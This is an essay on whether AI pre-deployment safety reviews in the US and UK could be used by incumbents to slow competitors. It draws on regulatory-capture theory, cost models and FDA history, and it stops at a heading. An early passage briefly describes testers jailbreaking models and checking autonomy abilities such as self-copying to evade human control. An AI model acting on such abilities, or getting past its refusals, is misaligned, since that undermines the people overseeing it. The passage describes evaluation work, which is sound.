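# Regulatory capture in AI model evaluation: can safety reviews be used to slow competitors?

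## What is regulatory capture, and what would prove it?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Economists and political scientists developed the idea in the twentieth century, largely from the history of railways, trucking, banking and broadcasting. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because governments, including those of the United States and Britain, have begun to examine frontier models (those at or near the highest capability at a given time) before release. Critics fear that established companies could use these reviews to hold back competitors. The opposite worry is that companies will persuade reviewers to be lenient.

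A delay that benefits an established developer does not by itself prove capture. In a hypothetical case, an incumbent and a new entrant submit comparable models to the same government testers in the same week. The testers finish with the incumbent's model in 20 days and the entrant's in 35, and during the extra 15 days the incumbent signs up customers who had been waiting to compare the two. The incumbent has gained from the delay, but the testers may have found a real weakness in the entrant's model, the entrant may have sent incomplete documents, or the testers' only specialist in biological weapons may have fallen ill. The incumbent may also have called a friend at the ministry. An outsider would see the same 15-day delay in each case. Only the call would point to capture, and a single call would not establish it, because capture is a pattern.

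### What the testers examine, and who they are

In a pre-deployment evaluation, evaluators test a model before its release to find out whether it can do dangerous things and how well its safeguards stop people from making it do them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the main areas: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people. Autonomy tests look for abilities a model would need to evade human control, such as copying itself. In safeguard tests, experts try to "jailbreak" the model, or get past its refusals.

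Safety test results are a matter of degree. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. Yet the testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. If every model has some weakness, a reviewer can always find a reason to go on testing, whether they want a pretext for delay or want to be thorough.

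Developers do much of this testing themselves or hire contractors for it. Two government bodies also test leading models, so the Federation of American Scientists slightly overstated the problem in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) when it complained that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by companies or by assessors they select.

In the United States this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the federal standards institute NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI's 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward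 safety* (2026). Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. Some of the work can take place in classified settings. CAISI is also the industry's main contact in the US government for testing, so its staff talk to the companies often as part of their job, and a log of those conversations would by itself be poor evidence of capture.

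Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, which says its funding is £66 million a year. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same view in November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), says that the institute is not a regulator and that the UK has no statutory power to obtain a model before release or to halt its deployment.

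### Voluntary testing, disclosure and approval

How much a review can delay a developer depends on its legal form. If testing is voluntary, a developer can decline to take part, or can release the model whatever the testers find, so any delay is the developer's own choice. However, a company that wants to stay on good terms with a government may not feel free to refuse. Testing by CAISI and UK AISI is voluntary. So is testing under the US framework connected with Executive Order 14409, the president's 2026 order on models with strong cyber capabilities. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not published it a month later, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

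A disclosure duty requires developers to publish or report something, but they do not have to wait for an answer. For example, the US government's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Reporting takes staff time, which a small company has less of, but it does not keep a model off the market.

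Under an approval regime, such as the one for new medicines, nobody may sell a product until an authority permits it. A reviewer can therefore keep a new company out of the market by being slow, without ever objecting to its product. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should consider such a regime for frontier AI, but recommends that they put several other measures in place first. Neither the US nor the UK government has adopted one. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in the summer of 2026 but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

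### From Stigler to a stricter definition

The best-known theory of why an industry might welcome regulation comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", whereas many people had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. He listed four favours an industry may seek from the state: money, control over the entry of new firms, measures that affect substitute or complementary products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), and legally enforced price-fixing.

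The core of the theory is Stigler's explanation of why industries so often prefer barriers to entry over subsidies. A subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms. He therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and that regulation will often also slow the growth of new firms.

Stigler's main test used state limits on the size and weight of trucks. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He found that limits were looser in states where farmers had more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer, so trucks competed less with the railways. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits on four-wheel trucks, and about a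 quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railway. It is hard to explain this difference if the only aim was to protect the roads.

Not all of Stigler's evidence shows regulation favouring big firms, though. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. He also listed procedural delay among the burdens that regulation places on an industry. Delay gives incumbents an advantage only when it slows their competitors more than it slows them.

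Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, observe that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although hardly anyone now discusses one without the other. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket listed overclaiming as the article's first weakness and gave Stigler's famous sentence about industries acquiring regulation as the leading example.

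Later writers have defined capture in very different ways. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), calls it the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, a developer that corrects a technical mistake in a draft test has captured the testers. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a stricter standard: regulation, in its wording or application, must turn "consistently or repeatedly" from the public interest to the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The stricter definition is more useful here because it distinguishes a review delayed by a company's call to the ministry from one delayed by a tester's illness.

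Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when an industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with none. They call it strong when the public would be better off without the regulation, or with a complete replacement. So even a proven case of capture would not settle whether a government should stop testing AI models, because the testing might only need to be fixed.

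### Four things that share a name

Stigler had in mind capture that blocks or slows new firms' entry into a market. In AI safety reviews, an incumbent would be doing this if it persuaded the testers to add a requirement because it expected a rival to struggle to meet it.

Corrosive capture is Carpenter and Moss's term for industry influence that weakens rules or their enforcement. They argue that much of the alarm about capture in recent decades has been about this kind. In one of their examples, two US banking regulators issued a series of rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s that exempted the institutions they supervised from state mortgage laws. In AI testing, corrosive capture might mean that developers get an awkward test dropped, or persuade testers to accept a company's own results instead of conducting a fresh examination. The entrant may well benefit from this along with everybody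 else.

There is some reason to expect corrosive capture, which weakens regulation, to be more common than capture that creates barriers to competitors. Carpenter and Moss discuss "cultural capture", in which regulators gradually adopt an industry's assumptions and vocabulary. They suggest that firms can agree more easily on a message of lighter regulation, which saves all of them money, than on a barrier that hurts some of them. They offer this as a conjecture about incentives, and it would fit AI less well if a few large developers shared an interest that the smaller ones did not.

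A rule may also burden entrants without anyone intending it. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's example of the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer but had high administrative costs that led many smaller banks to leave the market. Similarly, if a reviewer of AI models asks every developer for the same 300 pages of documentation, the company with a compliance department will answer first. This harm to competition may be a good reason to change the rule, but it isn't evidence that large companies wrote it.

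Finally, a government may have favourites of its own. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews, "because they're American companies". The administration reversed itself in October, by which time the British testers had gone 17 days without access, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The government put its own agencies first on grounds of nationality, which isn't capture unless a company pressed for the request. But if an industry lobbies for protection against foreigners and gets it at the public's expense, that is capture.

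### What Carpenter and Moss require as proof

Their standard has three parts, and a claim of capture needs all of them.

Proving capture starts with an account of the public interest. Carpenter and Moss allow different accounts, such as one based on what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or one based on the calculations of welfare economics, but they require the account to be "defeasible", meaning that someone could show it to be wrong. "The public interest requires safe AI" fails this requirement because no delay, however long, could contradict it. A usable account might be that testers should hold all models of similar capability to the same tests, and should take no longer than they need to find out whether a model gives serious help to someone making a biological weapon. People could dispute that account and check a safety review against it.

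This part of the proof is unusually hard in AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint (the outcome used to judge success in a drug trial) or an airworthiness standard. When nobody has set a test's purpose beforehand, outsiders have little basis for deciding whether an additional test is prudent, as an incumbent may claim, or sabotage, as an entrant may claim.

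The critic must then show that policy moved away from this public interest and towards the interest of the industry, or of some firms in it. This requires comparing the rule before and after a change, or comparing how similar models are treated under the same rule. For example, testers who required three tests might add a fourth that needs equipment only the incumbents own. Policy has shifted towards the incumbents if the new test adds nothing to what the testers know about danger, but not if it detects a danger that the other tests miss, even though the incumbents profit just as much in both cases.

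The remaining part is action and intent, meaning that the industry must have pursued the change and its efforts must plausibly have caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss find that this is the part critics most often leave out or replace with a motive. Even a frank document may not prove capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal regulator of railways. He wrote that the commission could be "of great use to the railroads" and would come to see things their way as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records a prediction by an interested observer. Checking whether the prediction came true requires looking at what the commission did.

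The same caution applies to general arguments that AI is prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* gives good reasons to expect it: the technology changes fast, the companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These reasons justify watching for capture but do not identify a case in which it happened.

### Why an incumbent's gain is not enough

Stigler advised scholars to infer the purpose of a regulation from who gains by it. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so a search for winners will always find some. An incumbent may gain through a mistake, by coincidence, because an agency has drifted from its task, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) adds that the interests of industry and the public sometimes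 coincide. His work on medicines suggests that early entrants can gain from an approval system without capturing it.

Carpenter and Moss give examples of scholars who made this mistake. In 1987 Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that US rules on workplace safety and the environment burdened small firms and industry in the South more heavily, and concluded that the rules had become "a predatory device". W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them, and presumed that the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. He may have been right, but the firms may also have stopped asking because American law is difficult to change or because the limits had public support.

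One can object that the standard is too strict. Companies seldom put their intentions in writing, and when tests are classified and rules unpublished, much of the written evidence would be unavailable anyway. Carpenter and Moss concede that they may miss real cases. They accept that risk because they think false alarms are far more common, and because people who allege capture so often go on to demand that the regulation be scrapped. That seems reasonable for scholars, but an official who has to decide this month whether a rival's complaint is honest cannot wait for complete proof. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that practical judgements will nearly always rest on inconclusive evidence. The sensible course is to state which parts of the standard the evidence meets and to describe the rest as suspicion.

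### An invented example: ten reviews

Suppose the story of the two developers repeats itself across ten models, using invented figures. Reviews of five models from incumbents take 20 days on average, and reviews of five from entrants take 35. The standard deviation, which measures how widely review times scatter around their average, is 15 days in each group. The entrants wait 75 per cent longer on average, which looks damning.

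With so few reviews, however, one or two slow ones can move an average a long way. The standard error of the gap measures how much it would vary by luck from one set of ten reviews to another:

√(15²/5 + 15²/5) = √90 ≈ 9.5 days

The gap of 15 days is about 1.6 times its standard error. With ten reviews, it would have to be about 2.3 times, or roughly 22 days, to pass the usual statistical test. If the testers treated both groups exactly alike, chance alone would still produce a gap of at least 15 days in either direction about 15 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with these data, runs from entrants being 7 days faster to 37 days slower. These figures are therefore not enough to tell whether the testers disfavour entrants or treat them fairly.

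More cases would help, but they are slow to arrive. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 15 days would require about 17 comparable reviews in each group, or 34 in all. CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations of all kinds by May 2026. Even a gap too large to attribute to chance would not show what caused it.

The files of the ten reviews would be more useful evidence than another two dozen averages. Comparing the date each developer first submitted its model with the date its documents were complete shows how much of the wait came before the testers could begin. A record of pauses shows whether the testers or the developer had to act next. If the entrants' 35 days include 14 in which the testers were waiting for answers to requests for data, then the testers spent 21 days on each entrant's model and 20 on each incumbent's, and those requests account for almost the whole gap.

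The next step is to compare the requests themselves. If the testers asked everyone the same questions and the incumbents had their answers ready, the entrants were at a disadvantage because they were inexperienced. If only entrants received a certain request, the record of contacts with rivals matters most, because it may show who suggested the request. Suppose an incumbent sent an email urging a test that it expected a competitor to fail or finish late, and the testers demanded that test within days. That would be direct evidence of action and fairly good evidence of intent. Several such sequences, across several reviews, would begin to look like the repeated pattern that the definition requires.

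No accepted index exists for turning such records into a verdict. An article in ProMarket describes this as a problem, along with the lack of qualified auditors to apply such an index without bias. A self-interested complaint may also be correct, because rivals know the technology and have every reason to look for each other's faults. Dates and emails cannot show whether it is, so the file should also contain what the additional test found.

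## How can a safety review slow a competitor?

In the example of the two developers, the incumbent gained 15 days on its competitor without spending anything. A company can also gain from a rule that costs it money, if the rule costs its competitors sufficiently more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out when this happens.

One of their examples is a dispute in American mining in which an industry-wide agreement raised wages. The increase hurt small firms more because they relied on labour, while the dominant firms relied more on machinery. The dominant firms could therefore gain by agreeing to higher wages.

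Salop and Scheffman compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive smaller ones out. The predator loses money faster than its victim and can only hope to earn it back later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if they stay in business, because rivals with higher costs sell less. Regulation is one way to do this. Salop and Scheffman point out that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

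### When a costly rule pays

Their model has one dominant firm and a group of small competitors that take the market price as given. Suppose a new rule raises costs for all of them. The dominant firm is better off, even if it sells no more than before, when

ΔP > ΔAC

ΔP is the rise in the market price that results from the rule, and ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, meaning its total cost divided by the number of units it sells. The price rises because the small firms now supply less:

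ΔP = k × ΔMC, where k = (1 − σ)s / [(1 − σ)s + d]

ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost, which is what they spend to supply one more unit, and k is the fraction of that rise added to the price. σ is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 per cent, the small firms increase their supply by s per cent and customers cut their purchases by d per cent.

If a dominant firm has 60 per cent of the market, s is 2 and d is 1, then k is about 0.44. If the rule adds $1.00 to the small firms' marginal cost, the price rises by 44 cents, and the dominant firm gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than that. In this example, the rule must therefore add more than 2.25 times as much to the small firms' marginal cost as to the dominant firm's average cost. If customers can easily go elsewhere, d is large, k is close to zero, and the strategy fails. A developer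 whose customers could switch to a free open-weight model (one that anyone with the hardware can run) would gain little unless the rule also covered that model.

Salop and Scheffman add that a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can increase industry profits when barriers keep new firms out and customers have few alternatives. Established developers could then all favour a burdensome review, even if none of them was targeting a particular rival.

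Coate and Kleit, in a working paper on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, compared the theory with the facts of two well-known antitrust cases and found that it fitted neither. They accept its logic but call its practical uses "extremely limited". Their criticism concerns antitrust theory about how firms deal with suppliers and distributors. The theory may work better for regulation, because a competitor can often find another supplier but not another government. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz themselves applied it to regulation in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (1984). Still, the criticism is a good reason to check the condition separately for each way a review could burden a competitor.

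### Fixed compliance costs

Much of what a developer spends on a safety review is a fixed cost. The developer pays the same for documents, lawyers and test engineers whether its model serves a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that earlier theory focused on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of serving the next customer, so it gives a competitor no direct reason to sell less. It helps an incumbent mainly when a rival leaves the market or decides not to enter.

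Suppose a review costs each developer $5 million. An entrant with annual sales of $50 million would spend 10 per cent of its revenue on the review, while an incumbent with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.05 per cent. If the entrant's profit margin before the review was below 10 per cent, the review would turn its profit into a loss.

But the incumbent has still spent $5 million. If half of every extra dollar of sales is profit, it needs $10 million in new sales to recover that, or a fifth of the entrant's sales. It can expect that much if the entrant closes and most of its customers switch to the incumbent. If five equal incumbents each pay for a review and split the entrant's customers evenly, each only breaks even. Raising fixed costs is therefore an inefficient way to push out one small company. It benefits incumbents more when it discourages a series of companies from starting up.

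Revenue can also be a misleading measure of what an entrant can afford. A start-up with $50 million in sales may have raised $2 billion from investors, and a $5 million review would take only 0.25 per cent of that. The review would annoy such a company but would hardly close it. The heaviest burden falls on a developer with modest sales and no rich backers, such as a university spin-off. Whether developers pay per company or per model also matters. Under a per-model system, an incumbent that releases ten models a year would pay $50 million, which is only 0.5 per cent of its revenue but enough to make it want a cheaper review.

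### Delay

The cost of a delay depends on how fast competitors improve in the meantime. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon": the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. A delay of 30 days is therefore 30/110, or about 0.27, of a doubling:

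2^0.27 ≈ 1.21

By this measure, the best models can handle tasks about 21 per cent longer at the end of the delay than at the start. If they could handle 20-hour tasks when a developer submitted its model, they could handle tasks of about 24 hours by the time that model came out. This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast.

A model that can complete tasks 21 per cent longer is not necessarily 21 per cent better. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal proportional increases in task length are not equally difficult to achieve. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The speed of the trend is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026)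 found that different ways of handling uncertainty about human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. An error of that size would put the 21 per cent figure for a 30-day delay between about 19 and 23 per cent. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A developer can work on its next model while testers review the current one. If every release waits 30 days, the whole schedule moves back by 30 days once, and the interval between releases stays the same. But the loss can grow from one model to the next if the developer needs the income from each model to pay for the one after it. Entrants are more likely to be in that position, so the same delay can harm them more than incumbents. An incumbent can keep selling its previous model during the review, while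 an entrant with only one product has to pay its staff for a month with nothing to sell.

Delay can also hurt the leading developer. Suppose its model is ready on day 0, and its competitors will have comparable models ready on day 90.

| Who waits 30 days | Leader releases | Competitors release | Leader's time alone in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 days |
| Everyone | Day 30 | Day 120 | 90 days |
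| The leader only | Day 30 | Day 90 | 60 days |
| The competitors only | Day 0 | Day 120 | 120 days |

A 30-day review that delays only the leader cuts its 90-day lead to 60 days. If the review delays only the competitors, the lead grows to 120 days, which is the result that critics of safety reviews fear. An equal delay keeps the lead at 90 days over developers that go through the same review. A foreign company outside it would still release on day 90, after the leader had been alone in the market for 60 days.

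The leader-only case is plausible, because the first model with a new capability worries testers most. By the time a second developer reaches the same level, testers have tests ready and some idea of what to expect. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could hand Chinese developers a victory. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

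Anthropic withdrew its two newest models the same month, after the government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. Within weeks, Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, released Kimi K3 and made its weights public, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* The timing shows why a leading American developer might oppose a review that covers only companies like itself, or might ask the government to extend the review to everyone else, though it doesn't show that Moonshot won any customers because of the restrictions.

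Delay favours incumbents only if the reviewer takes longer over entrants' models or entrants are less able to survive the wait. Slower treatment can have innocent causes, such as a queue that forms after the leader's model has gone through. Deliberate delay is also the easiest kind of favouritism to hide, because a reviewer can prolong a review just by asking another question.

### Tests that follow an incumbent's methods

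A developer that has tested its own models for years already has tests, a format for the results and staff who know both. When a government asks what good practice looks like, the developer will naturally describe its own. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that dominant technology firms often promote their internal procedures as "best practices", knowing that competitors with different designs or fewer resources will struggle to follow them. If a review requires those procedures, the incumbent's average cost barely rises (Salop and Scheffman's ΔAC is close to zero), so almost any rise in price would be profitable for it.

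The incumbent doesn't have to plan any of this. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture need not be corrupt, and that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers.

Suppose the testers require every developer to monitor its users for signs of weapons research. A company that runs its model on its own servers probably does so already. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, because its users run the model on their own machines. It might offer evidence that it removed dangerous material from the training data, but the testers have no procedure for judging such evidence. The company that hosts its own model benefits as long as the testers insist on monitoring. If they accept any method that reduces the risk by the same amount, its advantage shrinks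 to the time the other developer needs to show that its method works.

However, the testers may be right to insist. Filtering the data may not work as well as monitoring, and the open-weight model may be more dangerous. An incumbent's method may have become the standard because it finds problems that other methods miss. Reviewers can find out by trying both methods on models with known weaknesses. A reviewer who has never done this has little basis for requiring either method.

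### Private knowledge of the criteria

Some developers may know better than others what the testers want. The US government has not published its review framework, and it has classified the threshold that makes a model a "covered frontier model" subject to the framework. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If so, companies have to meet criteria they cannot read.

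An entrant may not be able to tell whether its next model will count as covered. It might prepare for a review it doesn't need, or announce a launch date and then be asked to wait. A developer that has been through several reviews can guess better, and it knows which documents the testers requested and which answers satisfied them. This knowledge helps only while the criteria stay roughly the same. If testers rewrite their methods for every generation of models, the experienced developer still knows whom to contact but otherwise has to start again too.

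Some secrecy is justified. Published test questions about pathogens could help someone make a weapon, and developers could train their models to pass a published test without making them any safer. Neither reason applies to the list of required documents, the order of the steps or the usual length of a review. Keeping those secret gives experienced developers an advantage over new ones.

### Dependence on company staff and tools

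Governments find it hard to hire people who understand the most advanced models, because companies pay much more. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel finds a drawback in each of the usual remedies. Secondments, in which company employees temporarily work for a regulator, build expertise but raise worries about people moving between regulators and industry. Regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under supervision, give officials practical experience but may lead to preferential treatment.

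Testers can depend on one company without doing it any favours. If they build their software around its models, they may need an extra week to connect that software to a newcomer's models. If half of them used to work there, they may regard its way of documenting a model as normal and everyone else's as incomplete. The company gains an advantage in both cases unless the testers adjust their tools or expectations for other companies.

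Outside evaluators also depend on companies for information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and state whether its findings relied on the missing material. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but competitors and the public have to trust much of the assessment without seeing the evidence. METR is not a regulator, but a government without its own access to models would face the same difficulty.

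It is less clear that testers' dependence on a company hurts entrants in particular. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on AI policy. The channels they named most often were agenda-setting (15 interviews) and advocacy (13). "Information management" came up in nine. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to weak AI regulation, no regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. This is opinion from a small group, but it fits Carpenter and Moss's suggestion that companies find it easier to unite behind lighter rules than behind barriers to entry. Testers who rely on one company's staff may be too lenient with that company as well as slow with its competitors.

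### Rules that cover one kind of developer

Any safety review needs a rule about which developers it covers, and those it exempts gain if customers regard their models as good substitutes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes several ways to set this rule. A threshold based on the number of employees could spare small companies that lack the staff to comply. One based on the cost of computing could confine regulation to expensive models and so limit barriers to competition. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the rules to large developers instead of to particular models or uses. Such statutory thresholds work against incumbents, at least as written.

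A boundary based on capability may instead cover many companies that are still trying to catch up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on developers, counts a system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. At METR's rate of progress, the length of task that models can handle doubles 3.3 times in a year, so a model that can only handle tasks a tenth as long as the leader's might still be included. This comparison is rough because time horizon is only one measure of capability.

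The same proposal deals with closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. A review limited to them would give open-weight developers an advantage. In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos (2026) similarly objects that requiring developers to get permission would bind law-abiding American companies while open-weight models spread beyond the system's reach. His title describes safety as a moat for incumbents, but by his account the companies inside the system would carry a burden that some competitors escaped. Such a system would shut out American entrants more effectively than foreign ones, so its value to an incumbent would depend on which group was the greater threat.

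The boundary can also separate companies that make general-purpose models from those that adapt them for particular uses, such as a medical chatbot. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to examine this choice. In its model, a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, a general-purpose developer builds the technology, and a specialist then adapts it. Weak rules that bind only the specialist can backfire in this model. Such rules would also be bad for competition, because the specialist, often the smaller company, would pay for risks that may have started with its supplier.

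### Complaints about a rival's product

A company can also ask the authorities to look into a competitor's model. OpenAI did something similar in March 2025, according to *Law Proofing the Future*. In a letter to the US government, it called the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek "state-controlled" and recommended banning its models. OpenAI would gain from such a ban, but that doesn't settle whether its security concerns were justified.

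Complaints are attractive because they cost little compared with the profits a delay can protect. Suppose a technical report on a rival's model costs $100,000 to prepare, and a 30-day pause in the rival's review would protect $2 million of the complainant's profits. The report is worth preparing if it has more than a 5 per cent chance of causing the pause. This calculation assumes that the reviewer pauses the review whenever a complaint arrives. If the review continues while someone checks the complaint, the complainant gains nothing unless the problem turns out to be serious.

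A company that complains about a competitor risks complaints in return. The British testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, so its competitors will have something to report. This may discourage large developers from complaining about each other, but it gives less protection to an entrant that cannot afford a team to search for faults in an incumbent's model.

Drug companies' petitions against generic medicines put reviewers in a difficult position, as did the Amazon researchers' report on Claude Fable 5, which came before Anthropic withdrew the model. A self-interested complaint can be correct, so a reviewer who ignored all such complaints would lose one of the best sources of information about unsafe models.

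### When a review helps an entrant

A review can also make an entrant's model easier to sell. A hospital or bank choosing between a famous developer and an unknown one can't test either model thoroughly, so it will often choose the famous one, which has more to lose from a scandal. If an independent body has examined both models and the buyer trusts its verdict, the entrant can compete without a long-established reputation.

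*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes checks that could support such a mark of quality. Outside auditors would evaluate developers' systems and practices against relevant standards and verify their safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information that a customer could not get. The proposal would help an entrant only if auditors would take on small developers at a price those developers could afford.

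On the earlier figures, if half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, the mark would have to bring the entrant $10 million in new business to recover a $5 million review, or 20 per cent of its $50 million revenue. If all of that revenue depends on the new model, a 30-day delay costs it another $4.1 million in sales and about $2 million in profit, which raises the growth it needs to 28 per cent. That is a lot of growth to expect from a certificate, but it is possible for a company that big customers have so far refused to consider. The incumbent also needs $10 million in new business to recover its review fee, but that is only 0.1 per cent of its revenue. So a mark narrows the gap between the two only if customers had been avoiding the entrant because they couldn't judge its safety, rather than because its model was worse.

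A common review may also save an entrant money, even if the entrant wins no new customers. If 20 large customers each require their own security review, and each review costs the entrant $300,000 in staff time, the total is $6 million. A single $5 million review that all 20 accept would save the entrant $1 million. But if half of them still require their own, the entrant pays $8 million for the common and separate reviews, $2 million more than it would without the common review.

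*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* describes a further benefit of shared rules. In its mathematical model, suitable standards for both the general-purpose developer and the specialist can leave both better off than with no regulation, because each can invest in safety knowing that the other must do its part. This assurance would be most useful to an entrant that builds on another company's AI model. The result is theoretical and assumes that the regulator chooses its standards well, so it doesn't show that any existing review provides this benefit.

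Salop and Scheffman allow for this too, noting that customers may be better off even at a higher price if a costly measure makes the product more valuable to them. A safety review can have that effect only if unsafe models sometimes fail it. If every model passes, passing gives customers no reason to choose an unknown developer, and the entrant has spent its $5 million on a certificate that all its competitors also have.

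## What does the review of drugs and medical devices show?

A drug company can't start selling a new medicine until the government approves it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made these decisions for decades, and its files show when each company applied and when it got an answer. Researchers have used those dates to work out which companies wait longest and why.

### How the FDA came to require proof that drugs work

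Under a 1938 law, manufacturers had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women abroad were taking for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, thought the evidence was too thin and refused to approve it, despite intense pressure from the company. By the autumn of 1961 foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Merrell had distributed it to nearly 20,000 Americans as an experimental medicine, and the FDA identified 17 American cases, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug prices since 1959, added provisions that the FDA had drafted to his own bill. Both houses of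 Congress passed the bill unanimously in October 1962, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

The 1962 amendments required manufacturers to prove, with well-controlled clinical studies, that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a drug could go on the market if the FDA didn't act in time. The FDA had 180 days to decide but could take longer if the review required it. A company could now benefit from a delay in the FDA's review of a competitor's drug.

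Applications also grew much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for one new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for another in 1968, according to figures quoted in Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. These were different drugs, but the prospect of preparing 167 volumes must have worried most small companies.

### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

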